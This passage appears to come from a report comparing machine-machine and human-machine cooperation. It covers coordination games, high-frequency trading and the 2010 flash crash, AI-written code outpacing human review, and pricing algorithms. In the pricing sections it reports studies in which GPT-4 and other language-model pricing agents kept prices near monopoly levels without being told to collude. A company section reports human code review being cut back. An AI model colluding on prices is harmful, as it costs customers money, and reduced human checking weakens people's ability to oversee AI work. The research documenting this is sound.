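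*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) uses a generative model to create new practice partners and searches for ones the agent handles badly. *CooT* (2025) trains an agent to adjust to its partner during the game, much as people adjusted to Carroll and colleagues' agents. Such an agent would need less prior knowledge of people, but its partner would have to put up with its first few mistakes.

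### Diplomacy

Players in the cooking game and in Hanabi share a score, so they have no reason to betray each other. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, and they need allies to get far but may also betray them. Players can't talk in the "no-press" version, so they have to infer from each other's moves who is willing to cooperate.

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further by self-play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that this kind of further training made an agent stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people. So an agent can start with human conventions and lose them through self-play.

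*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent trained without human data. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of the game, where there is nobody to ally with, but in the full game it played poorly with agents other than itself. A related agent did better against human-like players when the researchers stopped its training early, or when they limited it to moves suggested by a network that was trained on human games and not updated afterward.

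A more flexible solution is to charge the agent for departing from human play. It picks the strategy *π* that maximises

expected score − *λ* × *D*(*π*, human),

where *D* measures how far *π* is from what a model of human players would do, and *λ* sets the price of the difference. With *λ* at zero the agent ignores human habits, and with a very large *λ* it merely imitates people. The 2022 work on human-regularized learning reports that agents with such a penalty predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitators did, and played substantially better. Staying close to human conventions therefore doesn't require an agent to play only as well as a human.

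### Repeated games, with and without messages

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared all three pairings directly: two machines, two people, and one of each. They first ran 25 algorithms against each other in a large set of repeated two-player games. The only one that did consistently well was S++, which holds a collection of simple strategies and an aspiration level, the average payoff it tries to reach. It uses only strategies that could meet the aspiration, and after every *m* rounds it adjusts the aspiration towards its recent average payoff *R*:

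new aspiration = *λᵐ* × old aspiration + (1 − *λᵐ*) × *R*,

where *λ* is now a learning rate between 0 and 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma between the supermarket chain and the cart maker, steady cooperation gives each side 3 and mutual cheating gives each side 1. Suppose the program's aspiration starts at 4 and *λᵐ* is 0.9. Steady cooperation can't meet that aspiration, so the program tries to exploit its partner. If the partner cheats back, *R* is 1, and the aspiration falls to 3.7, 3.43, 3.19 and then 2.97. Steady cooperation now meets the aspiration, so cooperating becomes an option. Two copies of S++ go through much the same process and usually start cooperating quickly.

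S++ had more trouble establishing cooperation with people. In a first study, S++ and a human partner reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, although pairs of humans didn't cooperate consistently either. Crandall and colleagues then added messages to create S#, which uses ready-made phrases to announce what it plans to do under its current strategy and favors strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. In the final study, 66 people played three games through a screen that hid whether their partner was a human or S#.

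| Pair | Mutual cooperation without messages | Mutual cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | infrequent | about twice as frequent |
| A person and S# | infrequent | about twice as frequent |
| Two copies of S# | about as frequent as for people with messages | the most frequent of all |

The machine pairs cooperated clearly more than the others, which supports the claim that machines cooperate more readily with each other. But the mixed pairs did about as well as the human pairs, so people lost little by having a machine for a partner. Crandall and colleagues attribute the machines' lead to two habits. S# seldom deviated once it had established cooperation, and it generally did what it said it would. Many people stopped cooperating when it was going well, which almost always left them worse off, and a sizeable share broke promises. The researchers estimated that human pairs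 would have done nearly as well as the machine pairs if people had kept to both habits. People can learn these habits too, and contracts exist largely to enforce them.

Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, investigated why the silent version fails with people. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks worth different amounts of money. They earn most by alternating who gets the best set, but whoever gives way first has to trust the other to do the same next time. A safer arrangement gives both a decent set every round. Without communication, ten human pairs never found the alternating solution and mostly chose the safer arrangement, whereas machine pairs often alternated and almost never chose the safer arrangement. When a robot running S# gave its human partner no signals, the two cooperated in only about 25% of rounds. The rate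 more than doubled when the robot announced its strategy, and also when it only showed expressions and commented on how it "felt".

The machine penalty might have explained this, so Whiting and colleagues ran the silent game again with ten participants who faced a human secretly following the algorithm's instructions. The results were similar to those with the robot, which suggests that most of the effect came from the algorithm's strategy and relatively little from the machine label. This conclusion is tentative because there were so few participants. The drop in cooperation compared with human pairs was only marginally significant, though the rise in fighting was clearer.

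The loss was also unequal. In the silent game, people earned about half as much with the robot or the disguised algorithm as with an ordinary human partner, while the partner's earnings hardly changed. When the robot announced its strategy, people earned $0.76 a round and the robot $1.04. In 12 of those 22 pairings, the robot proposed at least once that it should always get the best blocks. People can therefore cooperate successfully and still get the smaller share. The robot's designers hadn't given it a preference for fairness, and a different choice of strategies might have changed the split.

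### Language-model agents

The agents in the older experiments knew only one game. A language model can explain itself in words and has learned from a large amount of human writing, so it seems likely to start with many human conventions that a self-play agent would have to discover. Human writing may also help two separately built models coordinate, since both have been trained on descriptions of the same customs. If so, the advantage of machine partners over human ones would be much smaller than in Hanabi.

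*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether language models can coordinate without agreeing on conventions in advance. In one of its games, a tiny version of Hanabi, the first player has one of two cards and can reveal which only by choosing an action. Two codes would work equally well. There is also a safe action worth 8 points that needs no code. As with the levers, an agent that plans only for a perfect partner may take an avoidable risk with a stranger.

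*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that people cooperated with agents designed to act fairly about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with selfish agents and, more surprisingly, with agents that always cooperated. Participants met a new partner in each of ten rounds, knew whether it was a human or a machine, and exchanged messages with it twice before choosing whether to cooperate. The study measured how people treat the agents, so it doesn't show whether two such agents would cooperate more with each other.

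Developers increasingly train language models further by trial and error, and some of that training may be with other models. If it rewards only results, the models could drift away from human conventions, much as a Diplomacy agent that had started by learning from 150,000 human games became worse at playing among human-like players.

### What it costs to train for human partners

Training agents to cooperate with strangers lowers their scores with their own training partners only slightly, where researchers have measured it. Hanabi agents trained with Other-Play scored 23.93 with their training partners, compared with 23.97 for agents trained without it. For a stronger type of agent, the scores were 24.06 and 24.09. Both types lost less than 0.05 of a point out of 25 and became far better partners for strangers. The loss can be larger, as in the lever game, where pulling the odd lever forgoes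 a tenth of the best possible score. Crandall and colleagues' games had no such trade-off, because the messages that helped S# cooperate with people also helped it cooperate with its own copies.

Collecting human data is probably the larger expense. Self-play can generate millions of games cheaply, but according to the 2021 work on human decision models, developers rarely have that much access to human players. Carroll and colleagues got a clear improvement from about 16 games per kitchen, but a kitchen game is far simpler than a negotiation over credit terms.

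Whether developers will pay depends on whom their agents deal with. A cart maker whose customers are mostly people has good reason to buy a sales agent that copes with them. If most orders come from other firms' agents, the developer will train the sales agent mainly with agents, and the few remaining human customers will deal with one that has had little practice with people. The shift towards machine partners that the four-step argument predicts could therefore widen the gap. But a customer who gets a bad deal because a sales agent misreads her can still go elsewhere, as long as another seller wants her business.

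## Speed: financial markets where machines already deal with machines

On a stock exchange, a few millionths of a second can decide who gets a trade, and people have left the fastest part of the market to programs. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) note in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* that people on trading floors and at desks still handled the large majority of financial trades in the 1990s and early 2000s. Nearly all the major markets are now electronic. Finance is probably the longest-running case of machines dealing mostly with machines, and it has unusually good records of how everyone else fared. The programs are much simpler than today's AI agents, since most do one narrow task by rules that people wrote.

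### How a race to trade works

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which is a list of standing offers to buy or sell it. When a new order matches an offer on the list, the exchange's computer makes the trade. If several offers match, the one with the best price goes first, and among equal prices the oldest goes first.

Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell 400 shares in a London company at £10.00. Share futures in Chicago jump, and the London shares are now worth £10.01.

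1. The £10.00 offer is out of date, or "stale". Every fast firm's program receives the news from Chicago at practically the same moment.
2. Several programs send orders to buy at £10.00. The firm that made the offer sends a message to cancel it.
3. The exchange's computer puts the messages in a single line and deals with them one at a time.
4. If a buy order is first in line, its sender gains £4 and the firm with the stale offer loses £4. If the cancellation is first, nobody trades. Everyone further back receives a message that they were too late.

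The firms in the race all have the same information, but one of them still makes money because the exchange's computer has to process one message first, however close together they arrive. Firms therefore spend heavily on microwave links between cities and on space next to the exchange's computers to be very slightly faster than their rivals. Economists call profiting from this speed advantage latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message arrives.

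### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data don't show these races, because an order that fails never changes the order book, so Aquilina and colleagues also needed the messages from failed orders. The UK's financial regulator used its legal powers to get the data from the London Stock Exchange, about 2.2 billion messages covering the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. The researchers counted a race whenever at least two participants went after the same offer at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

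A typical share among the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a change on a screen, at least 25,000 times as long. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's but overtook it because of random delays inside the exchange.

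About 22% of the trading volume in these shares took place in races, or as much as 44% on the researchers' broadest definition of a race. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses. Of the offers taken in races, these six firms took about 80% but had posted only 42%, so much of the money went to them from other participants.

The average race was worth only about £2. Races cost other investors money indirectly, because a firm that posts offers expects to lose some races and protects itself by setting its selling price a little higher and its buying price a little lower. The gap between the two prices, called the spread, is what investors pay to trade immediately. Aquilina and colleagues divided the profits from races by the value of all trading outside races and got 0.53 basis points, or 53p on a trade of £10,000. Investors paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points,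 so an exchange without races could make trading about 17% cheaper. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide, the researchers estimated the sum at stake at about $5 billion a year (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion).

The races result from the exchange's rules, so different rules could end them. The researchers favour frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects the orders that arrive within a short interval and settles them together at one price. Machines would still do the trading, but being a few millionths of a second ahead would rarely matter.

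### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indices already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash started in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were worried about European debt that day, and by 2:30 p.m. standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

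At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded and 3,600 after a minute in which 40,000 were. It sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual orders with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

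High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though there weren't enough long-term buyers for what it had already sold. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

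The fast traders then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The official report calls this a "hot-potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7% in about the same time.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could still send, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction. More buyers had appeared by then. The price steadied and soon began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

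Trading in individual shares took longer to recover, partly because many firms' systems had paused so that staff could check whether the prices were real and how much risk the firm was running. Some firms switched to manual trading, but volume had risen almost tenfold and their staff could keep up with only some of the shares. Others withdrew from the market completely. With so few real offers left, some orders were matched with placeholder quotes that market makers had posted far from any sensible price, and some shares sold for a penny or for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the shares' earlier values. Many came from small investors, some of whom had left standing instructions to sell if the price fell. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and after the close the exchanges agreed to cancel all of these trades.

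The fast programs did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell in the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied the 16 most active of these accounts in the E-Mini market. The accounts had made up about 34% of trading volume over the three previous days, and they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on those days or on the day of the crash. Traders who limit themselves to 4,000 contracts can't absorb a sale of 75,000, so their ordinary behaviour was enough to make the crash worse. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

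Sources disagree about the fund's part. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data company Nanex argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately, while another study found that half of its sell orders were of this kind.

The SEC soon introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. Under the rule, as described in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), all US exchanges must stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moves by 10% within five minutes. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but might be too short after major news. Programs can easily send new orders within five seconds, but a person needs longer to check whether a price is a mistake.

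### Who gained from automated trading

Aquilina and colleagues say that the move from human to electronic trading clearly lowered the overall cost of trading. They think the cost of races is too small for ordinary households to worry about when saving for retirement. Large investors have more reason to care about a possible 17% saving.

These findings are consistent because investors pay less than they did when people ran the market, but more than they would if exchanges ended the races. Most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, whereas firms were still measuring their speed in thousandths of a second around 2010 and only later in millionths. So most of the benefit to investors probably came from automation itself, and the latest gains in speed seem to have done little for them. A market can therefore automate trading without rewarding every further increase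 in speed.

Floor traders and dealers who used to earn the spread probably lost the most, since they were excluded from both the dealing and its proceeds. For someone with a pension fund, automation made trading cheaper and removed a human intermediary she had never met.

People have largely stopped trading in the fastest part of the market, but not entirely. In an update on US futures markets, CFTC (2019) found that the automated share of trading had fallen in only one product, futures on the NASDAQ 100 share index. Total trading in that product grew from 134 million to 176 million contracts while that share fell, so a market can evidently grow without its automated share rising.

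People still make the important decisions, though seldom while a trade is happening. They choose the programs and set limits beforehand, and afterwards they can cancel trades and change the rules. During the crash on 6 May, the right to decide was of little use to some of them for some minutes. The mutual fund company had told its program in advance to ignore the price, and the program did so through the whole crash and part of the recovery. A small investor with a standing order to sell had also decided earlier, and her order worked badly in a situation she hadn't foreseen.

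The proceeds also go to people. Investors own the shares, and other people own the trading firms that collect the $5 billion. The effect on people outside the industry is more like a small fee than exclusion.

### When human review is the slow step

A software company that uses AI faces a similar mismatch in speed. Developers normally submit each change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the main code. If AI makes writing code much faster, the company can wait for its reviewers, add more reviewers, or accept some changes with less human review.

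*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. They reached that target in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90% of the proposed changes.

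| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Proposed changes that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of proposed changes more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment. The company also sent much of the work to automated reviewers and, late in the study, began approving some changes automatically.

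The merge rate fell slightly, as did the share of changes that undo earlier ones (reverts). In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. A high merge rate is also weaker evidence of quality once the check before merging has become more lenient.

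People slowed the work down where they were still involved. After the target came in, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), by contrast, reports that developers merged coding agents' changes faster on average than human ones. The agents' changes were narrower, which may explain the difference, and the study's comparison doesn't hold the developer constant, as He and colleagues' does. Lack of review is another possible reason. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged changes made jointly by a person and an AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

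It is less clear that reviewers treat AI-written code worse than other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People formally reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, including those with no sign of AI, so reviewers may be spreading their attention over more code.

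The company in He and colleagues' study fits the third step of the four-step argument fairly well, except that the pressure came from a manager's target rather than a rival. When human checking couldn't keep up, the company reduced it. The company can still reverse that choice, but staff who have read less of the code will be less able to judge whether it should. This problem would be more serious for a board of directors that stopped checking on automated managers. The case may not be typical, since the company was keen on AI and didn't limit its developers' spending on the tools.

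### How far trading resembles cooperation between AI agents

High-frequency traders mostly compete. In a race, the winner's gain is the other firm's loss, and in the flash crash each program was unloading contracts that the others didn't keep either. These markets show that machines can deal with each other faster than any person can, but they provide little evidence that machines are better at building trust or reaching agreements that help both sides.

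The programs can't prefer machine partners, either. E-Mini traders don't see who is behind an offer, and the exchange matches orders by price first and time second. A person who offers a better price than the machines therefore trades first, and speed decides only between offers at the same price. In the earlier formula, the exchange makes the cost *c* of dealing with a person about the same as the cost of dealing with a machine, because every share of a given kind is identical and nobody has to explain anything. An agent that orders carts, by contrast, knows whom it is dealing with and has to discuss specifications and credit terms.

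People also built and police the exchanges. All E-Mini trades go through one system, so a single safeguard could stop them within seconds. British researchers could study failed orders because a regulator had the power to demand the records. Agents that bargain privately between two firms would have no shared system to pause, and perhaps no common record of their agreements, unless someone required them to use such a system.

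## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

Two rival cart makers can cooperate by keeping their prices high at the supermarket chain's expense. If they have agreed on the price, they are a cartel. Economists call it tacit collusion if each keeps its price high only because it expects the other to respond to a price cut with one of its own. Software now makes many pricing decisions, and *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) lists petrol stations and supermarkets among the businesses that use it. Unlike high-frequency traders in a race, two sellers can both profit by competing less aggressively.

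The customer is a party to the sale and can refuse to buy, but she has no part in the coordination between the sellers. That coordination costs her some of what she would have gained in a competitive market, and the money goes to the sellers' owners.

### Why a price cut may not pay

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) uses a market simple enough to work out by hand. Sixty customers each buy one item from the cheapest seller and will pay at most 4. Prices are whole numbers, the items cost nothing to make, and sellers with the same price share the customers equally. Competition should bring the price down to about 1, because a seller that charges less earns nothing.

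Two sellers that both charge 4 split sixty customers equally and earn 4 × 30 = 120 each per round. A seller that cuts its price to 3 wins all sixty customers and earns 180. If both then charge 1 for a round before going back to 4, the seller that cut its price earns 180 + 30 = 210 over the two rounds, less than the 240 it would have earned if both had kept charging 4.

With three sellers, a one-round price war is no longer enough to deter a price cut. Each seller earns 80 per round by charging 4. A seller that cuts its price earns 180 in the first round and 20 during the price war, for a total of 200, compared with 160 over two rounds if it keeps charging 4. The cut takes customers from two rivals instead of one, so only a longer price war would deter it.

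A program can learn all this by trial and error. Most studies use a method called Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table. For every combination of prices that the sellers might have charged last round, the table holds an estimate of what each possible price would earn in the long run. After each round the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best estimate for next round).

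Here *α* sets how fast new experience replaces old, and *δ* sets how much future profit counts. The program starts by choosing prices at random and experiments less over time. At first, its estimate for a cut from 4 to 3 is high because the cut earns 180. Once the rival has learned to respond with low prices, the estimate for the round after a cut is low, which lowers the estimate for cutting.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that such programs do learn to collude. Their two sellers offered slightly different products and chose among 15 prices, so each table had 3,375 entries. The programs could not communicate, had no instructions to collude and knew nothing about the market in advance. The researchers measured the result by where profits ended up between competition and monopoly:

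*Δ* = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A value of 0% means full competition, and 100% means that the sellers together earn as much as a single owner would. Markets with two programs averaged 85%, those with three averaged 64%, and those with four averaged 56%.

Prices could also stay high because the programs had not learned to undercut each other profitably. To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In a typical case, where both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13% in the next period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and on average it cost the program that made it 3 to 4% of its long-run profit. Programs with no memory of past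 prices, which can't punish a cut, earned little more than the competitive profit.

### Long training and unfamiliar rivals

With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to stabilize, which would take about eight years for a seller that changed its price every five minutes. Prices start to rise well before then, but a firm would still have to go through a long stretch of more or less random pricing.

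A firm could instead train its program in a simulation, where a whole session takes seconds, but the program would then have the same difficulty with unfamiliar partners that Hanabi agents have. When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained program with one it had not trained against, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%. Further learning recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original time, but the programs had to do that learning against each other in the market.

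Careful selection of programs may avoid this problem when there are only two sellers. Werner ranked trained programs by how much they earned across all situations and how hard they were to exploit. In two-seller markets, the best 100 had all learned the same rule, known as win-stay, lose-shift. A program following this rule charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 last round or both charged 1, and otherwise charges 1. Two firms that independently picked programs this way would reach the monopoly price within a few rounds. In three-seller markets, only 26 of the best 100 had learned that rule. About half had learned longer punishments, most of them specific to the rivals they had trained with.

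### Language models as price-setters

Language models avoid the training problem because a firm can instruct one in plain words and use it in almost any market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) treats this as the main reason to think firms would use them for pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. Each copy set one firm's price in each of 300 periods. It could see past prices and its own sales, and it wrote notes for use in the next period. The instructions asked for the highest long-run profit and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a program.

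Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and the exact wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version told the model to avoid anything that undermined profitability, and another pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. A manager could easily write either instruction without thinking of collusion. Both led to high prices, but under the first, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist, and prices in some runs exceeded the monopoly price.

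The models' notes give some idea of why prices stayed high. Of about 88,000 sentences the models wrote, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. When Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the model charged substantially more. So the text does influence the price, but such sentences are rare enough that price wars are probably only part of the explanation.

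Calvano and colleagues left open whether collusion depends on the sellers using the same kind of algorithm. Fish and colleagues report that their result also holds when the firms use different algorithms, and with the much more capable GPT-5.2. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where sellers offer several products and choose how much of each to supply, the models divided the market between them. These experiments show that language models collude with each other, but none includes a human seller, and the models might have colluded just as readily with a person.

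### Markets of people, of algorithms and of both

Werner made the missing comparison with Q-learning programs. He recruited 313 people for the market with sixty customers and ran it with either two or three sellers. Participants played three repeated games, each with new human partners, and every round had a 95% chance of being followed by another. They knew which sellers were algorithms. The algorithm's profits went to a participant who made no decisions, so taking customers from it still cost another person money. The mixed markets used the best algorithm from the simulations, which no longer learned. The table gives the average price, where 1 is the competitive price and 4 is the monopoly price.

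| | People only | One algorithm | Two algorithms | Three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | – |
| Three sellers | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

In markets with two sellers, these algorithms clearly colluded more with each other than with people. A person and an algorithm did about as well as two people; the difference between 2.48 and 2.61 could easily be due to chance. Practice helped people, but two people playing together still averaged only 2.84 in their third game.

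With three sellers, the algorithms' advantage in keeping prices high mostly disappears. Three algorithms kept prices higher than three beginners did, but by the third game the people's prices had reached 2.40, and Werner found no significant difference between the two groups. Prices also did not differ significantly when two algorithms were joined by a person rather than a third algorithm. Prices were lowest with one algorithm and two people, because the people had to coordinate with each other and with the algorithm, and most failed to.

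The comparison somewhat favors the algorithms, because their averages come from programs playing the partners they had trained with, while the people met strangers and played 53 rounds in all. Given how far profits fell when Calvano and colleagues swapped the partners, some of the gap between 2.61 and 3.97 may be due to the algorithms having trained together.

Werner estimates that in the last game, 61% of people facing a single algorithm settled on the monopoly price. Another 29% repeatedly waited for the algorithm to return to 4, undercut it at 3, and charged 1 in the next round. As calculated earlier, this earns 210 every two rounds instead of 240, so these people were giving up money. People who drop out of a profitable arrangement are poor partners, as Crandall and colleagues also found, but when the arrangement is a high price, their dropping out benefits customers.

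The program's strategy seems to matter more than the fact that it is a program. Normann and Sternberg (2021) found that prices rose when one of three sellers was an algorithm and the others were human, the opposite of what happened in Werner's experiment. With four sellers they found no significant difference. They had programmed the algorithm to follow a version of tit for tat, and participants who were sure they faced an algorithm did not collude significantly more or less than those who were unsure. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) likewise found that people's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depended on whether the algorithm they faced imitated humans or maximised profit.

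There is also evidence that machines are not generally more cooperative than people. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of Q-learning programs in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated more in all twelve, and significantly more in eight. Programs that experimented more cooperated more than people, but only where the rewards for cooperation were very high and future payoffs mattered a lot. This may explain Werner's result for two sellers, since collusion in his market earns four times as much as competition, the game is very likely to continue, and he chose settings with an unusual amount of experimentation.

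These experiments also bear on the claim that competition rewards firms for dealing through machines. In Werner's experiment, a firm that was the only one using an algorithm gained little from it in a two-seller market and could be worse off with three sellers. In a 2022 version of their paper, Normann and Sternberg report that the firm with the algorithm earned significantly less than its rivals, although it had raised prices for everyone. A firm with an algorithm profits from collusion when the other sellers have algorithms too. Firms may also adopt pricing software for other reasons, such as saving staff time, and collude as a by-product.

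### German petrol stations

Something similar seems to have happened outside the laboratory. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs. Their 2020 working paper reported that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations that had competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. A margin of 10 cents a litre, for example, would become 12.8 cents.

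The stations without competitors are important here. If the software had simply been better at predicting demand, they should have gained as well.

The researchers did not know which stations had the software, so they inferred it from sudden, lasting changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes came around when the software became widely available. A station might also adopt software because its local market is already changing. To account for this, the researchers used the decisions of each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at a single station. This makes the result more credible, but something else that changed pricing at both stations in a town at once could still look like joint adoption.

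The algorithms are trade secrets, so it is unclear whether they had learned to punish price cuts. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss another route to high prices, in which competitors use the same supplier's software and coordinate through that supplier. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software firm.

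Not every automated price comes from a learning program. A survey cited by Werner found that 27% of the pricing tools outside firms offer to sellers on sites such as Amazon are said to learn by themselves, while 44% of suppliers use simpler methods such as fixed rules. More capable systems are arriving, though. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as recent users of generative AI for pricing. They also cite 2026 research by Adams and others in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster, which doesn't by itself show that they colluded.

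### Where competition law stands

According to Calvano and colleagues (2020), antitrust policy typically targeted explicit agreements and was fairly lenient towards tacit collusion. This was because regulators thought people could hardly collude without talking to each other, and because a remedy is hard to devise, since a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore what its competitor charges. Programs that learn to collude by watching prices leave no messages or meetings for an investigator to find.

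That gap still appears open in 2026. In their August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues describe regulators around the world as still working on new guidelines, and they treat rules for language-model pricing as a future matter. Enforcers have meanwhile warned companies not to blame the software. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." He added that a company can't claim a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. This matters most to a company already suspected of an agreement, because a speech doesn't make it illegal to charge high prices without one.

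The law can deal more easily with cases where people did coordinate through software. If competitors knowingly let a common supplier align their prices, investigators can examine their contracts and conversations. Even making an algorithm readable may be legally risky. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advised clients in 2023 not to publish information about their pricing algorithms, since regulators could take it for communication or tacit collusion. Publishing source code, which would let two programs cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, could therefore count against the firms that do it.

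Regulators can still look at the code in private. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies demand a suspect program and test in a simulation of its industry whether it punishes price cuts, which they could never do with a sales manager. For a language model, the agency would also need the exact instructions, because a sentence or two can change the price so much. Fish and colleagues observed high prices without telling the models to collude, so a ban on such instructions would not have applied.

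A more familiar remedy is to keep enough sellers in the market. In Werner's simulations, adding a third seller lowered the algorithms' average price from 3.97 to 2.26. Among experienced people, the price fell only from 2.84 to 2.40. If real pricing software behaves similarly, a merger that reduces three sellers to two would raise prices more when algorithms set them than when people do. An authority can block such a merger without proving that the sellers had an agreement.

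## Standards and trial markets built for AI agents

Two petrol stations' pricing programs can respond to each other without communicating, because each can see what the other charges. An agent that orders shopping carts, by contrast, must find a seller, explain the order, show that its firm stands behind it, and pay. Since 2024, technology and payment companies have published protocols for each of these steps, and Anthropic and Microsoft have built trial markets where agents deal with each other. These protocols are the shared formats that, according to the four-step argument, make machines easier to deal with than people.

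### One order of carts, step by step

Suppose the supermarket chain needs another 400 carts in late 2026, and both firms have adopted the new standards.

The chain's agent starts with its own firm's software, checking how many more carts the stores need and looking up makers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, gives stock records, search engines and other tools a common format for listing what an agent can do with them. The agent can use an unfamiliar tool without a programmer writing a new connection for it.

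Next it contacts the cart maker's agent. Google's 2025 Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers this step. The cart maker's agent publishes a short file with its address and its skills, such as quoting prices and confirming delivery dates, and the two agents exchange requests and replies in a format both can process. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists competing standards, including one from IBM, and describes the field as fragmented. Two agents benefit from a standard only if both owners have chosen it.

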